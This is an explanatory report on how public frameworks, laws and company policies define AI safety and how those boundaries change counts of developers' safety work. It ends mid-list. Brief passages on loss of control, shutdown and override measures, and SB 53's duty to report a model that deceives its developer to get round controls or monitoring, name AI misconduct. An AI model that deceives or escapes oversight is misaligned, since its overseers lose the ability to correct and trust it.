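# Broad and narrow definitions of AI safety in public frameworks, and what they do to counts of developers' safety work

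## What a definition of AI safety decides

AI safety is the research and practice of preventing harm from artificial intelligence. People in the field test what models can do before release, study how they work inside, look for ways to supervise them, and write rules for the companies that build them. People disagree about how far the field extends. In its introduction to the *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a meeting of governments, companies and researchers at Bletchley Park that November, the UK government acknowledged that the term has no universally agreed definition. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned before the summit that there was little agreement on which risks the term covers.

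Public bodies disagree mostly about whether AI safety includes bias, privacy, misinformation and similar social harms. Some include them. Others limit the word "safety", or the safety duties they impose, to mass-casualty misuse (such as an attack with a biological weapon built with an AI system's help) and loss of control, where AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining it is hard or impossible.

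A count of an AI company's safety work depends on which definition of safety is used. A company with one team on privacy and another on dangerous capabilities could have one safety team or two. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that the boundary of a field also influences who works with whom, which researchers are seen as experts, and whose concerns are heard when politicians discuss the subject.

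### Harm, risk and effort

Harm is damage to someone, or to something people value. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers possible harms to individuals, organisations, society and the planet. Choosing which harms to include settles much of what a definition of AI safety covers. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) recounts that system-safety engineers have tried for decades to reduce the risk of physical harm to an acceptable level. Governments and researchers now press them to add systemic harms, such as the ways AI can reinforce unfair patterns across a society.

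Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Multiplying the two makes a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a million deaths equal to one expected death a year. NIST defines risk as a function of both but leaves the weighting open. So two people can accept the same facts and still disagree about whether rare disasters or everyday harms deserve more work.

The companies in question build general-purpose AI. Governments at Bletchley Park started the *International AI Safety Report* (the Report), a survey of the science chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, as opposed to narrow AI, which does one task or a few similar ones. They call any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI a developer, so the term includes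 a small firm that puts someone else's model into a recruitment product.

In ordinary use, a frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly adaptable model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later rounds of training. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Because the legal threshold is based on computing power, a company that reached the same ability with less computing would fall outside the legal definition but still be a frontier developer in the ordinary sense.

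Developer effort is what a developer puts into safety work, which can be measured in papers, staff, money or compute (the computing power used to train, test and run models). A large team can achieve little, so these inputs are weak evidence about how safe the company's models are.

### Safety, security, ethics and trustworthiness

Engineers had a fairly settled definition of safety before AI. The baseline definition in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. It includes the word "unacceptable" because nobody can remove all risk, and each industry judges for itself how much to tolerate. *AI Safety* (Habli and McDermid) explains that traditional safety managers worried about accidents, mostly physical ones.

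Fearnley and Habli class both discriminatory hiring software and loss of control over a superintelligent system as later additions to that baseline. This makes it harder for either side of the present dispute to claim the original meaning. Their case seems stronger for the hiring software, because loss of control might well cause deaths, which engineers have always counted as harm. The newer concern is that humanity could lose its say over its own future even if nobody is physically harmed.

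Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose to separate security from safety by intent, so that security deals with attackers. Their example is a message sent over a network. If noise on the line garbles the message by accident, the recipient can detect the error with a checksum, a short number that the sender computes from the text. A checksum does not help against an attacker who rewrites the message, because the attacker can compute a new one to match. To guard against that, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. In the same way, a self-driving car may handle ordinary traffic well and still be open to remote hacking.

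Misuse does not fit neatly under either safety or security. A person who coaxes weapon instructions out of a chatbot intends harm, but need not break into anyone's computer. Lin and colleagues put tricking a model past its filters under security, yet they list content filters among the tools of safety. Bengio and colleagues divide the terms differently. Their glossary includes protection against malicious misuse in safety, and defines security as resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. Someone who counts "safety staff" at a company has to know which usage the company follows, or a whole team may be left out of the count because of its name.

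AI ethics and AI safety overlap, but neither contains the other. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that much ethical work on AI is about power, legitimacy or justice and does not aim to reduce harm. For example, even if software that decides who receives a state benefit made no mistakes, one could ask what gives the state the right to hand such decisions to a machine, or whether a rejected applicant is owed an explanation. Testing the same software for racial bias can belong to both ethics and safety, because it serves fairness and also prevents harm.

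Trustworthiness is the broadest of these ideas. A trustworthy-AI framework lists several properties a good AI system should have, including safety.

### Two boundaries

Definitions of AI safety tend to be either broad or narrow. Broad definitions cover bias, privacy violations, misinformation and other social harms as well as catastrophes. Narrow ones cover only very large harms, mainly loss of control and mass-casualty misuse.

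Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a similar pair of definitions. Under the Safety Conception, which they defend, a research project is part of AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The Catastrophic Conception confines the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harms from *future* systems. A definition based on catastrophic risk need not be limited to future systems, because companies already apply safeguards against catastrophe to models that are on sale.

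Safeguards meant to stop a model from helping people make biological weapons are the clearest case of work that counts as safety under both broad and narrow definitions. The harm is physical and could be enormous, and hardly anyone would deny that preventing it is safety work. Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it could give a novice real help in making such a weapon. If the developer cannot rule that out, it may train the model to refuse certain requests, add filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and watch for users who try to get round these measures. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out this kind of help.

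Testing a hiring tool for bias counts as safety work only under the harm-inclusive boundary. A tester might submit pairs of job applications that are identical except for a name suggesting the applicant's sex or ethnic origin, and compare the scores. People rejected by a biased tool are harmed, and the Ada Lovelace Institute lists discrimination in sifting job applications among accidental harms, along with self-driving car crashes. A catastrophic-risk boundary excludes the test even if thousands of employers use the tool and the combined damage is large, because the damage consists of many separate rejections, none of which is a catastrophe. If the tool is narrow AI, a framework for frontier models would also exclude the test because of the type of technology involved.

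The harm-inclusive definition covers everything the catastrophic-risk definition does, so it gives a count at least as large for the same body of work. How much larger depends on how much work the developer does on social harms, which can vary widely between companies.

### Three ways to draw a line

A framework needs a test for what belongs in it. The test can be a minimum severity, such as a number of deaths, or a set of pathways, meaning the ways harm comes about. It can also be a list of properties a system should have, with each problem filed under the property that is missing.

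California's lawmakers combined severity with pathways. In SB 53 a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
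- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A risk is "catastrophic" in the law's sense only if it meets the severity threshold and arises through one of the listed pathways. Suppose a bank relies on a frontier model and loses $2 billion because of the model's arithmetic errors. The loss is large enough, but arithmetic errors are not among the pathways, so the risk of that loss doesn't count. Expert help with a crude chemical weapon is among the pathways, but if the weapon could injure a dozen people at most, the harm is too small to qualify.

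The UK government used only pathways to choose the subjects of the 2023 summit. It named misuse and loss of control but set no minimum number of deaths. "Misuse" could cover anything from a forged invoice to a pandemic, and only the government's examples (biological attacks, cyberattacks, interference with critical systems) show that it meant the more serious kinds. When a definition names pathways without a threshold, examples like these help readers judge how broad it is.

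The standard example of a list of properties is NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the same guidance, which NIST is now revising. It lists seven properties of a trustworthy system: the system does its job correctly and consistently, is "safe", withstands attacks and mishaps, has people who answer for it and are open about it, lets users understand how it works and what its outputs mean, protects personal information ("privacy-enhanced"), and is "fair", which includes controlling harmful bias. "Safe" is close to the engineers' meaning, that under defined conditions the system must not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. The bias test on the hiring tool therefore goes under "fair", and protection of the applicants' data under "privacy-enhanced".

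Fearnley and Habli offer a useful way to compare such different lines. A concept of harm can widen vertically, to include milder cases, or horizontally, to include new kinds of harm. Counting low mood after long conversations with a chatbot as a safety problem widens it vertically, while counting discrimination widens it horizontally. NIST's definition of "safe" is broad vertically, since it sets no minimum number of victims, but narrow horizontally. "Broad" and "narrow" are therefore shorthand, because a definition can be broad in one direction and narrow in the other.

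### Covering a harm and calling it safety

A public body can deal with a harm at length without calling it a safety matter, as NIST does with bias. In its guidance, NIST gives fairness and privacy their own sections but uses "safe" only for dangers to life, health, property and the environment. It would be a mistake to cite NIST either for the view that bias is an AI *safety* problem or for the view that bias matters less.

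By contrast, the UK government adopted one of the broadest definitions in 2023, describing AI safety as the "prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", whether deliberate or accidental, physical, psychological or economic. But it limited the summit to misuse and loss of control, and left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies and national policy. The government could therefore be cited in support of either a broad or a narrow view of AI safety, depending on whether one quotes only the definition or only the agenda.

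The mismatch is smaller in the 2026 Report, but it can easily confuse readers. In the glossary, Bengio and colleagues define a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". The report, which has "AI Safety" in its title, also has sections on job losses and the weakening of human autonomy. It puts these harms in a separate category of systemic risks, and its glossary entry for safety does not mention them.

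Laws need particular care because a legislature may limit a duty without taking a view on what "safety" means. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Lawmakers may have left privacy to other laws, rather than decided that it has nothing to do with safety.

### Why a share needs a boundary and a denominator

People often express a developer's safety effort as a share, such as the percentage of its research that is safety research. The definition of safety determines the numerator, while the denominator could be, for example, all research staff, all employees, all published papers or all research compute. Ten safety researchers make up 10% of a research staff of 100 but 1% of a workforce of 1,000. Broadening the definition to include privacy and fairness teams can change the share just as much, even if nobody at the company does anything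 differently.

Readers cannot use a percentage to compare companies, or one year with the next, unless they know what it counts as safety work and what total it is a share of. One company may look twice as committed as another because its staff count bias testing as safety work and the other's do not. Readers who know both the definition and the total can at least work out what a second figure would have to count to be comparable.

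Anyone estimating what share of a developer's work is safety work, or judging someone else's estimate, does best to start by reading where each framework draws the line. The next step is to examine the reasons for a broad or narrow definition, since the choice needs a defence. Only then can they sort the developer's work into what counts and what doesn't. Published counts of papers, staff and compute come last, because anyone who starts from the published percentages accepts someone else's definition, often without knowing what it is.

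## Trustworthy-AI frameworks and where they place safety

A reader can find out what a trustworthy-AI framework covers under "safe" by checking which heading it lists familiar harms under. Five harms cover most disputes: a biased hiring tool, leaked personal data, misinformation, help with building a weapon, and loss of control. A reader can also check whether a harm has to be large to count under "safe", or whether its size only affects how urgently someone should deal with it.

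### The NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide that the US Congress asked for in a 2020 law. NIST wrote it for organisations of any size and sector that design, build, deploy or use AI, so most of its intended readers are nowhere near the frontier. A developer's work might sort under its seven characteristics like this (the examples of work are illustrations, not NIST's):

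| Characteristic | What it requires | Work that would go here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid and reliable | The system does its intended job accurately and consistently | Reducing a chatbot's factual errors |
| Safe | The system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Testing a chatbot for dangerous medical advice |
| Secure and resilient | The system withstands attacks and recovers from mishaps | Guarding a model against theft |
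| Accountable and transparent | People can find out how the system came about and who answers for it | Publishing a description of the training data |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its outputs mean | Studying what happens inside a model |
| Privacy-enhanced | The system protects personal information and people's control over it | Removing home addresses from training data |
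| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The system does not discriminate, and its makers look for bias | Comparing a hiring tool's scores for men and women |

NIST took its definition of "safe" from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 trustworthiness vocabulary from two international standards bodies. The full wording adds that the system must not cause such danger "under defined conditions". A system can be unsafe under this definition without harming anyone, so a delivery robot that rolls into traffic is unsafe even if every driver brakes in time.

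The definition's reference to defined conditions ties safety to a stated use. A talking toy may be safe for the ten-year-olds its maker designed it for but dangerous for a toddler. NIST covers such cases partly under "valid and reliable", where it asks for systems that keep potential harm to people low even in unexpected settings. Some work that an engineer would call safety work therefore falls under a characteristic other than safety.

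Most bias and privacy problems fall outside "safe" because they do not endanger anyone's life, health or property, but some do. If diagnostic software misses heart disease in women more often than in men, the bias endangers health, and fixing it fits under both "safe" and "fair". A leaked address can put someone who is hiding from a violent partner in physical danger. Whether a defect falls under "safe" depends on what it can lead to, which isn't always clear from a team's name.

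The framework uses severity only to prioritise safety risks. NIST wants organisations to give the most urgent attention and the most thorough risk management process to risks that could cause serious injury or death. A risk of minor injury is still a safety risk, but it has lower priority.

The catastrophic harms are harder to place than the social ones. NIST mentions abuse and misuse of a model under "secure and resilient", along with the theft of models and training data. Help with building a weapon fits there as a form of misuse, but its consequences fit under "safe". Loss of control has no heading of its own. The closest practices NIST recommends, listed under "safe", are real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down a system, modify it or have a person intervene when it departs from its expected behaviour. NIST took these from ordinary engineering and points to transport and healthcare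 as models. They would apply to a faulty warehouse robot as much as to a system trying to avoid shutdown.

Misinformation does not fit clearly under any of the seven. A chatbot's false statement is a failure of reliability, but a person can also use a reliable chatbot to write a thousand false news stories.

### The OECD principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 as a legally non-binding recommendation to governments. OECD ministers revised the text on 3 May 2024, partly in response to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, now endorse the principles.

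Five of the principles describe what AI systems, and the people responsible for them, should be like:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
- respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy;
- transparency and explainability;
- robustness, security and safety;
- accountability.

The OECD puts the biased hiring tool and the leaked data under its second principle, as matters of rights. NIST lists them under properties of the system, and neither document puts them under its safety heading.

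The OECD's safety principle is looser than NIST's definition. Systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable safety or security risk in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions. "Unreasonable" leaves room for judgement, as "unacceptable" does in the engineers' definition. The OECD doesn't list what a safety risk endangers, so it is unclear whether, for example, psychological harm counts. Because the principle covers safety, security and misuse together, someone counting safety work can put both help with weapons and model theft under it, and avoids the awkward choice between two headings that NIST leaves open.

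In 2024 the OECD added to its principles that people should have the means to override, repair or take out of service a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This is the closest the principles come to addressing loss of control. Like NIST's shutdown advice, it applies to any misbehaving system and is not limited to disasters.

The 2024 text addresses misinformation in two places. The rights principle now includes dealing with misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression. Under the safety principle, mechanisms should now also be in place, where technically feasible, to strengthen "information integrity", roughly the accuracy and trustworthiness of the information people receive. So a developer that builds a watermark to identify AI-made images could cite the safety principle to justify calling this safety work. That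 support is fairly weak, though. In its account of the update, the OECD lists safety, privacy, intellectual property and information integrity as separate concerns, which suggests that it added information integrity to the safety principle without regarding it as a kind of safety.

### One list for weapons and bias

NIST published a companion to its framework in July 2024, the Generative AI Profile, which NIST, in *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes as help for organisations in identifying the risks unique to generative AI. The framework starts from properties that a system should have. The Profile starts from twelve things that can go wrong:

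- easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- confabulation, where a model states falsehoods with confidence;
- dangerous, violent or hateful content;
- data privacy;
- environmental impacts;
- harmful bias and homogenisation (output that becomes too uniform);
- human-AI configuration, which includes people trusting a system too much or becoming attached to it;
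- information integrity, which includes misinformation;
- information security;
- intellectual property;
- obscene, degrading or abusive content;
- risks from components that a developer gets from others.

The list is alphabetical, and weapons information comes first only because NIST calls the item "CBRN". Its position is not evidence of NIST's priorities. The list does not indicate whether harmful bias matters less than nuclear weapons or just as much.

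The Profile is also poor evidence that NIST regards bias as a *safety* risk. NIST labels each of the twelve risks with the characteristics from the 2023 framework that the risk affects. The labels for weapons information include "safe". Harmful bias is labeled "fair" and "valid and reliable", but not "safe". The labels for privacy include "safe" as well as "privacy-enhanced", so a person who counted safety work by these labels would include some privacy work that the wording of the 2023 definition seems to leave out.

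The Profile covers many more kinds of harm than a catastrophic-risk boundary does. But its list of twelve risks has no heading for loss of control, which is one of the two main harms that boundary is based on.

### The revision of the NIST framework

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. According to NIST's page on the framework, one of the plan's actions for NIST is to revise the framework to eliminate references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* reports this instruction alongside a demand that AI systems sold to the government reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas", which suggests a motive.

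It isn't clear how much the instruction would change. It does not mention privacy, bias or fairness. But NIST's 2023 text describes fairness as including "concerns for equality and equity", so an editor could delete a few words there or rewrite the whole characteristic. The definition of "safe" mentions none of the three subjects and could stay as it is. The plan names the framework but not the Generative AI Profile, which has much more to do with misinformation.

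NIST has been slow to produce the new text. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework among work still to come. A month later Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, proposed a NIST guide to AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, that would use the existing framework's definitions of the trustworthiness characteristics. In August NIST asked for comments on its draft on testing, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which also builds on the existing framework. NIST's website still carried the 2023 text that month, with a notice that a revision was in progress, and no new version appears to have come out by December 2026.

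The vocabulary around the framework has changed faster than the framework itself. Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, NIST is replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" in its communications, and the page of the programme responsible for the framework now refers to "SI trustworthiness". The page still covers ordinary testing and standards and gives the contact address of the "AI RMF Team", so the new term does not mean that the programme has narrowed its work to hypothetical systems far beyond human ability.

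Anyone who counts safety work using the NIST list should name the version. If the revision drops or narrows the fairness characteristic, a developer's total under the whole list could fall even if its staff do the same work as before.

### China's framework and the word *ānquán*

TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, published the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260 the country's most influential AI standards body. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, timed the release for the annual cybersecurity awareness week, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

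The Chinese title uses the word *ānquán*, which covers both "safety" and "security", so a translator into English has to pick one each time. The full Chinese title of a related national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), contains *ānquán* twice. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translates the first as part of "cybersecurity" and the second as "safety". English readers therefore cannot infer from the word "safety" in such a document that its drafters were distinguishing it from security.

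The framework also differs from NIST's in its structure. Safety, in this wide sense, is the heading over everything else, and the social harms are under it. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) describes the first version as addressing the safety, ethics and social implications of AI. The committee divided the risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise when people apply it. Bias and discrimination are in the first group, as a fault of models and algorithms, next to weak robustness. So is the illegal collection of personal data. The second group has four parts:

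- risks in cyberspace, such as false content and cyberattacks;
- risks in the real world, including the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons;
- cognitive risks, such as feeds that show people only what they already agree with;
- ethical risks, where the possibility that AI becomes uncontrollable appears alongside social discrimination.

All five of the test harms are therefore *ānquán* risks. Loss of control, which many people in the West treat as the centre of AI safety, is in the same subgroup as discrimination. This is an especially clear case of a harm-inclusive boundary, although the breadth of the Chinese word partly explains it.

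The committee issued version 2.0 in September 2025. It added a third group for the wider consequences of AI use, such as effects on employment, and, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, gave detailed technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life. Sheehan and Singer find growing concern in the new version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The committee gave catastrophic harms more attention while keeping the social ones. China Daily quotes a commentator named Hong, who said that with version 2.0 China was responding to "consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI". If so, the committee has reversed the Western arrangement, since NIST treats safety as one part of trustworthiness, while the Chinese framework makes trustworthy use one of the aims of safety governance.

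The 2025 standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and has an annex listing 31 risks in training data and generated content, in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", and the second is discriminatory content. A Chinese developer that reports a large *ānquán* team may therefore be counting people who screen a chatbot's answers for political content. Neither NIST's "safe" nor the OECD's safety principle would cover that work, and many readers outside China would call it censorship. The same team may also include people who test for weapons knowledge. Without a breakdown, its size is not comparable with that of a "safety team" in California.

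### Two ways to count from a list

Someone measuring a developer's work against a trustworthy-AI framework can count only the work under "safe" or everything on the list. (This choice doesn't arise with the Chinese framework, which puts the whole list under safety.) Both readings are legitimate if the person states which one they used, but each gives some odd results.

A count of only the work that fits NIST's definition of "safe" includes work on dangers to life, health, property and the environment, but leaves out most work on bias and privacy. It also leaves out research into what happens inside a model, which NIST puts under "explainable and interpretable", and protecting a model from theft, which it puts under "secure and resilient". People at frontier developers commonly regard both as safety work. Safety engineers who object to broad usage might welcome the exclusion of bias and privacy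 work, but a frontier developer would probably protest at both sets of omissions.

Counting the whole list brings all of that back, along with bias, privacy and transparency, but it also includes a great deal of ordinary product development. NIST treats validity and reliability, which include accuracy, as the base for the other characteristics, so a team that raises a model's score on factual questions counts as working on trustworthiness. At many developers, this would cover a large part of the research staff. The whole list is therefore wider than the harm-inclusive boundary, which covers only work to prevent harm. Anyone who wants the harm-inclusive figure has to add their own rule, such as excluding accuracy work unless its main purpose is to prevent some harm.

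A hypothetical developer with 400 research staff shows how the figures differ. Sixty of the 400 work in the teams below. The count excludes ordinary product teams under the rule about accuracy.

| Team | People | "Safe" only | Whole list | Catastrophic-risk boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons tests and filters | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Human oversight and shutdown | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
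| Dangerous medical advice | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Protecting the model from theft | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Privacy | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Bias | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Share of research staff | | 7.5% | 15% | 7.5% |

The table places the weapons team under "safe" because the team tries to prevent deaths. Someone following NIST's remarks on misuse could put that team under "secure and resilient" instead, which would reduce the "safe" total to 18 people, or 4.5%. The last column includes the security team on the assumption that thieves could remove the safeguards from a stolen model and use it to cause a catastrophe.

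Counting by "safe" and counting by the catastrophic-risk boundary both give 30 people, but only 20 people are in both counts. The medical team's work falls under "safe" because NIST's definition has no severity threshold, so it covers bad advice about a drug dose even though that endangers only one patient at a time. Preventing a thousand separate poisonings a year would still not count as work on a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53, because the law's threshold applies to a single incident.

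## Laws, codes and company policies limited to catastrophic risk

Some laws, codes and company policies apply only to the most capable AI models and deal mainly with harm on a very large scale. They differ on how large the harm must be and how it must come about. Two people who count only a developer's safety work on catastrophic risk can therefore get different totals if one uses the definition in California's law and the other uses the one in a company's own policy.

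### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter 2024 bill. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin.

In the text that AGORA reproduces, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets every one of these conditions (the cases on the right are illustrations):

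| Condition | A case that fails it |
| --- | --- |
| The risk is foreseeable and material | A chain of accidents so unlikely that no expert would plan for it |
| It comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model | A fault in a hospital's own small diagnostic model |
| The model would "materially contribute" to the harm | A terrorist uses a chatbot only to translate a hotel booking |
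| More than 50 people would die or suffer serious injury, or property damage would exceed $1 billion | An attack that injures exactly 50 people and destroys little |
| The harm would come from a single incident | Ten thousand unrelated frauds of $200,000 each |
| The model would do one of the three things the law lists | A chatbot reveals millions of medical records by mistake |

The words "storage" and "use" extend SB 53 to models that nobody outside the company can access. A thief could copy a stored model, and staff could give an unreleased one too much freedom on the company's own computers. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. A count of safety work under SB 53 can therefore reasonably include the team that protects the weights.

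SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. If a criminal directs each step and the model only writes the code, the attack falls outside that wording, even if it does $5 billion of damage. The legislature's introductory findings mention AI-enabled hacking without this restriction, but developers' duties depend on the definition. So a team that stops ordinary hackers from using a model is working on a risk that the law covers only in part.

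The law also excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the broader class that includes frontier models. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk of harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. An earlier version of the bill also exempted risks of a loss in the value of equity, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the enacted text does not.

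The number 50 is a drafting choice rather than a natural boundary. Another committee analysis, apparently of an earlier version of the bill, gives the threshold as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

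The law sets a lower threshold for reporting. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. One injury is enough if it results from loss of control of a frontier model, or from someone stealing or tampering with the weights. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get round its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A count of incident-response work under SB 53 could therefore include events far smaller than the catastrophes the law defines.

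### New York's RAISE Act and the federal proposals

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended act closely tracks California's SB 53 in many respects, with a few important differences, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment aligned some key definitions with California's, and the act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to another law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

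Older summaries of these laws can mislead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares New York's "critical harm", at 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, with California's catastrophic risk, at 50 or more deaths. The New York figure predates the March amendment, so it needs to be checked against the amended statute. The California figure omits serious injuries, which SB 53 counts as well as deaths.

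Neither state's law covers bias. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and bills, which focus on matters such as bias and discrimination. A company's bias team may therefore do work that another state's law requires.

The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act were still proposals in Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

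### The EU's broad definition and short list

The EU's AI Act has a much broader definition. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and it must be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on them. The definition sets no number of victims. (The International AI Safety Report uses "systemic risk" differently, for harm from widespread deployment across society, whereas the EU's term also covers a single attack with a biological weapon.)

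The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) turns this definition into tasks for companies. The independent experts who led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter describe the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Their chapter is for providers of the most advanced models.

A company that signs the Code looks for systemic risks in two ways. It draws up its own list, starting from the five things in the Act's definition. It also has to assess four specified risks, whatever else it finds:

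- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or worse;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks that a model makes possible;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The Code's four risks are broader than the pathways in SB 53. Its cyber risk includes helping human attackers, and its definition of loss of control does not require any deaths. It also covers manipulation, which the Californian definition leaves out. But the drafters limited some of the four risks with words such as "large-scale" and "significantly", which clearly exclude minor cases such as a single forged email.

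The final Code mentions discrimination in several places, though not as one of its four specified risks. The examples that companies draw on for their own list of risks include non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment and democratic processes. The Code also lists "discriminatory bias" among the model tendencies that can be a source of systemic risk. Its entry on manipulation mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, which would cover a campaign that targets people by religion or ethnic origin.

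A company therefore has to consider discrimination, but it can conclude that the discrimination it finds is not a systemic risk. It could argue that the problem is not specific to the most advanced capabilities, because older and weaker models can also rank job applicants unfairly. A critic could reply that only an advanced model could run the whole hiring process for thousands of employers, and that this makes the harm both new and widespread. The Code partly supports this reply by treating a risk's dependence on a model's reach as a contributing factor, but it still requires a systemic risk to be specific to advanced capabilities.

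CSET, the Georgetown research centre, also summarises the arrangement as four risks that providers must always assess and a duty to identify others, including risks to fundamental rights. A count that uses "the EU definition" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which part it means. A large project on discrimination by frontier models could count as safety work under the Act's wording, but would not count under the four specified risks.

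### What the companies track

Companies wrote their own policies before these laws took effect, and some have since added separate documents to comply with the laws. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 12 companies with published policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind show how much the policies vary.

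OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, appears to be the latest version. It was still in use in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, as the framework defines them, in its upcoming model Astra. The framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which is far above California's threshold.

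OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* gives five criteria for tracking a risk: it should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (AI adds something that was not there before), and either instantaneous or irremediable. Bias in hiring is plausible and measurable, but it would probably fail the last two criteria, even if the total damage were severe, because employers discriminated long before AI and the harm usually builds up over many decisions.

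In May 2026 OpenAI added a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators. It covers the EU Code's four risks and includes California's threshold in its definition of systemic risk, but it refers to more than 50 "fatalities", while the law also counts serious injuries. OpenAI says its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. It also says it builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats rather than nuclear and radiological ones, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A framework can therefore name a risk on which the company does relatively little work.

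Anthropic also has two documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on a page updated on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

- help for people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
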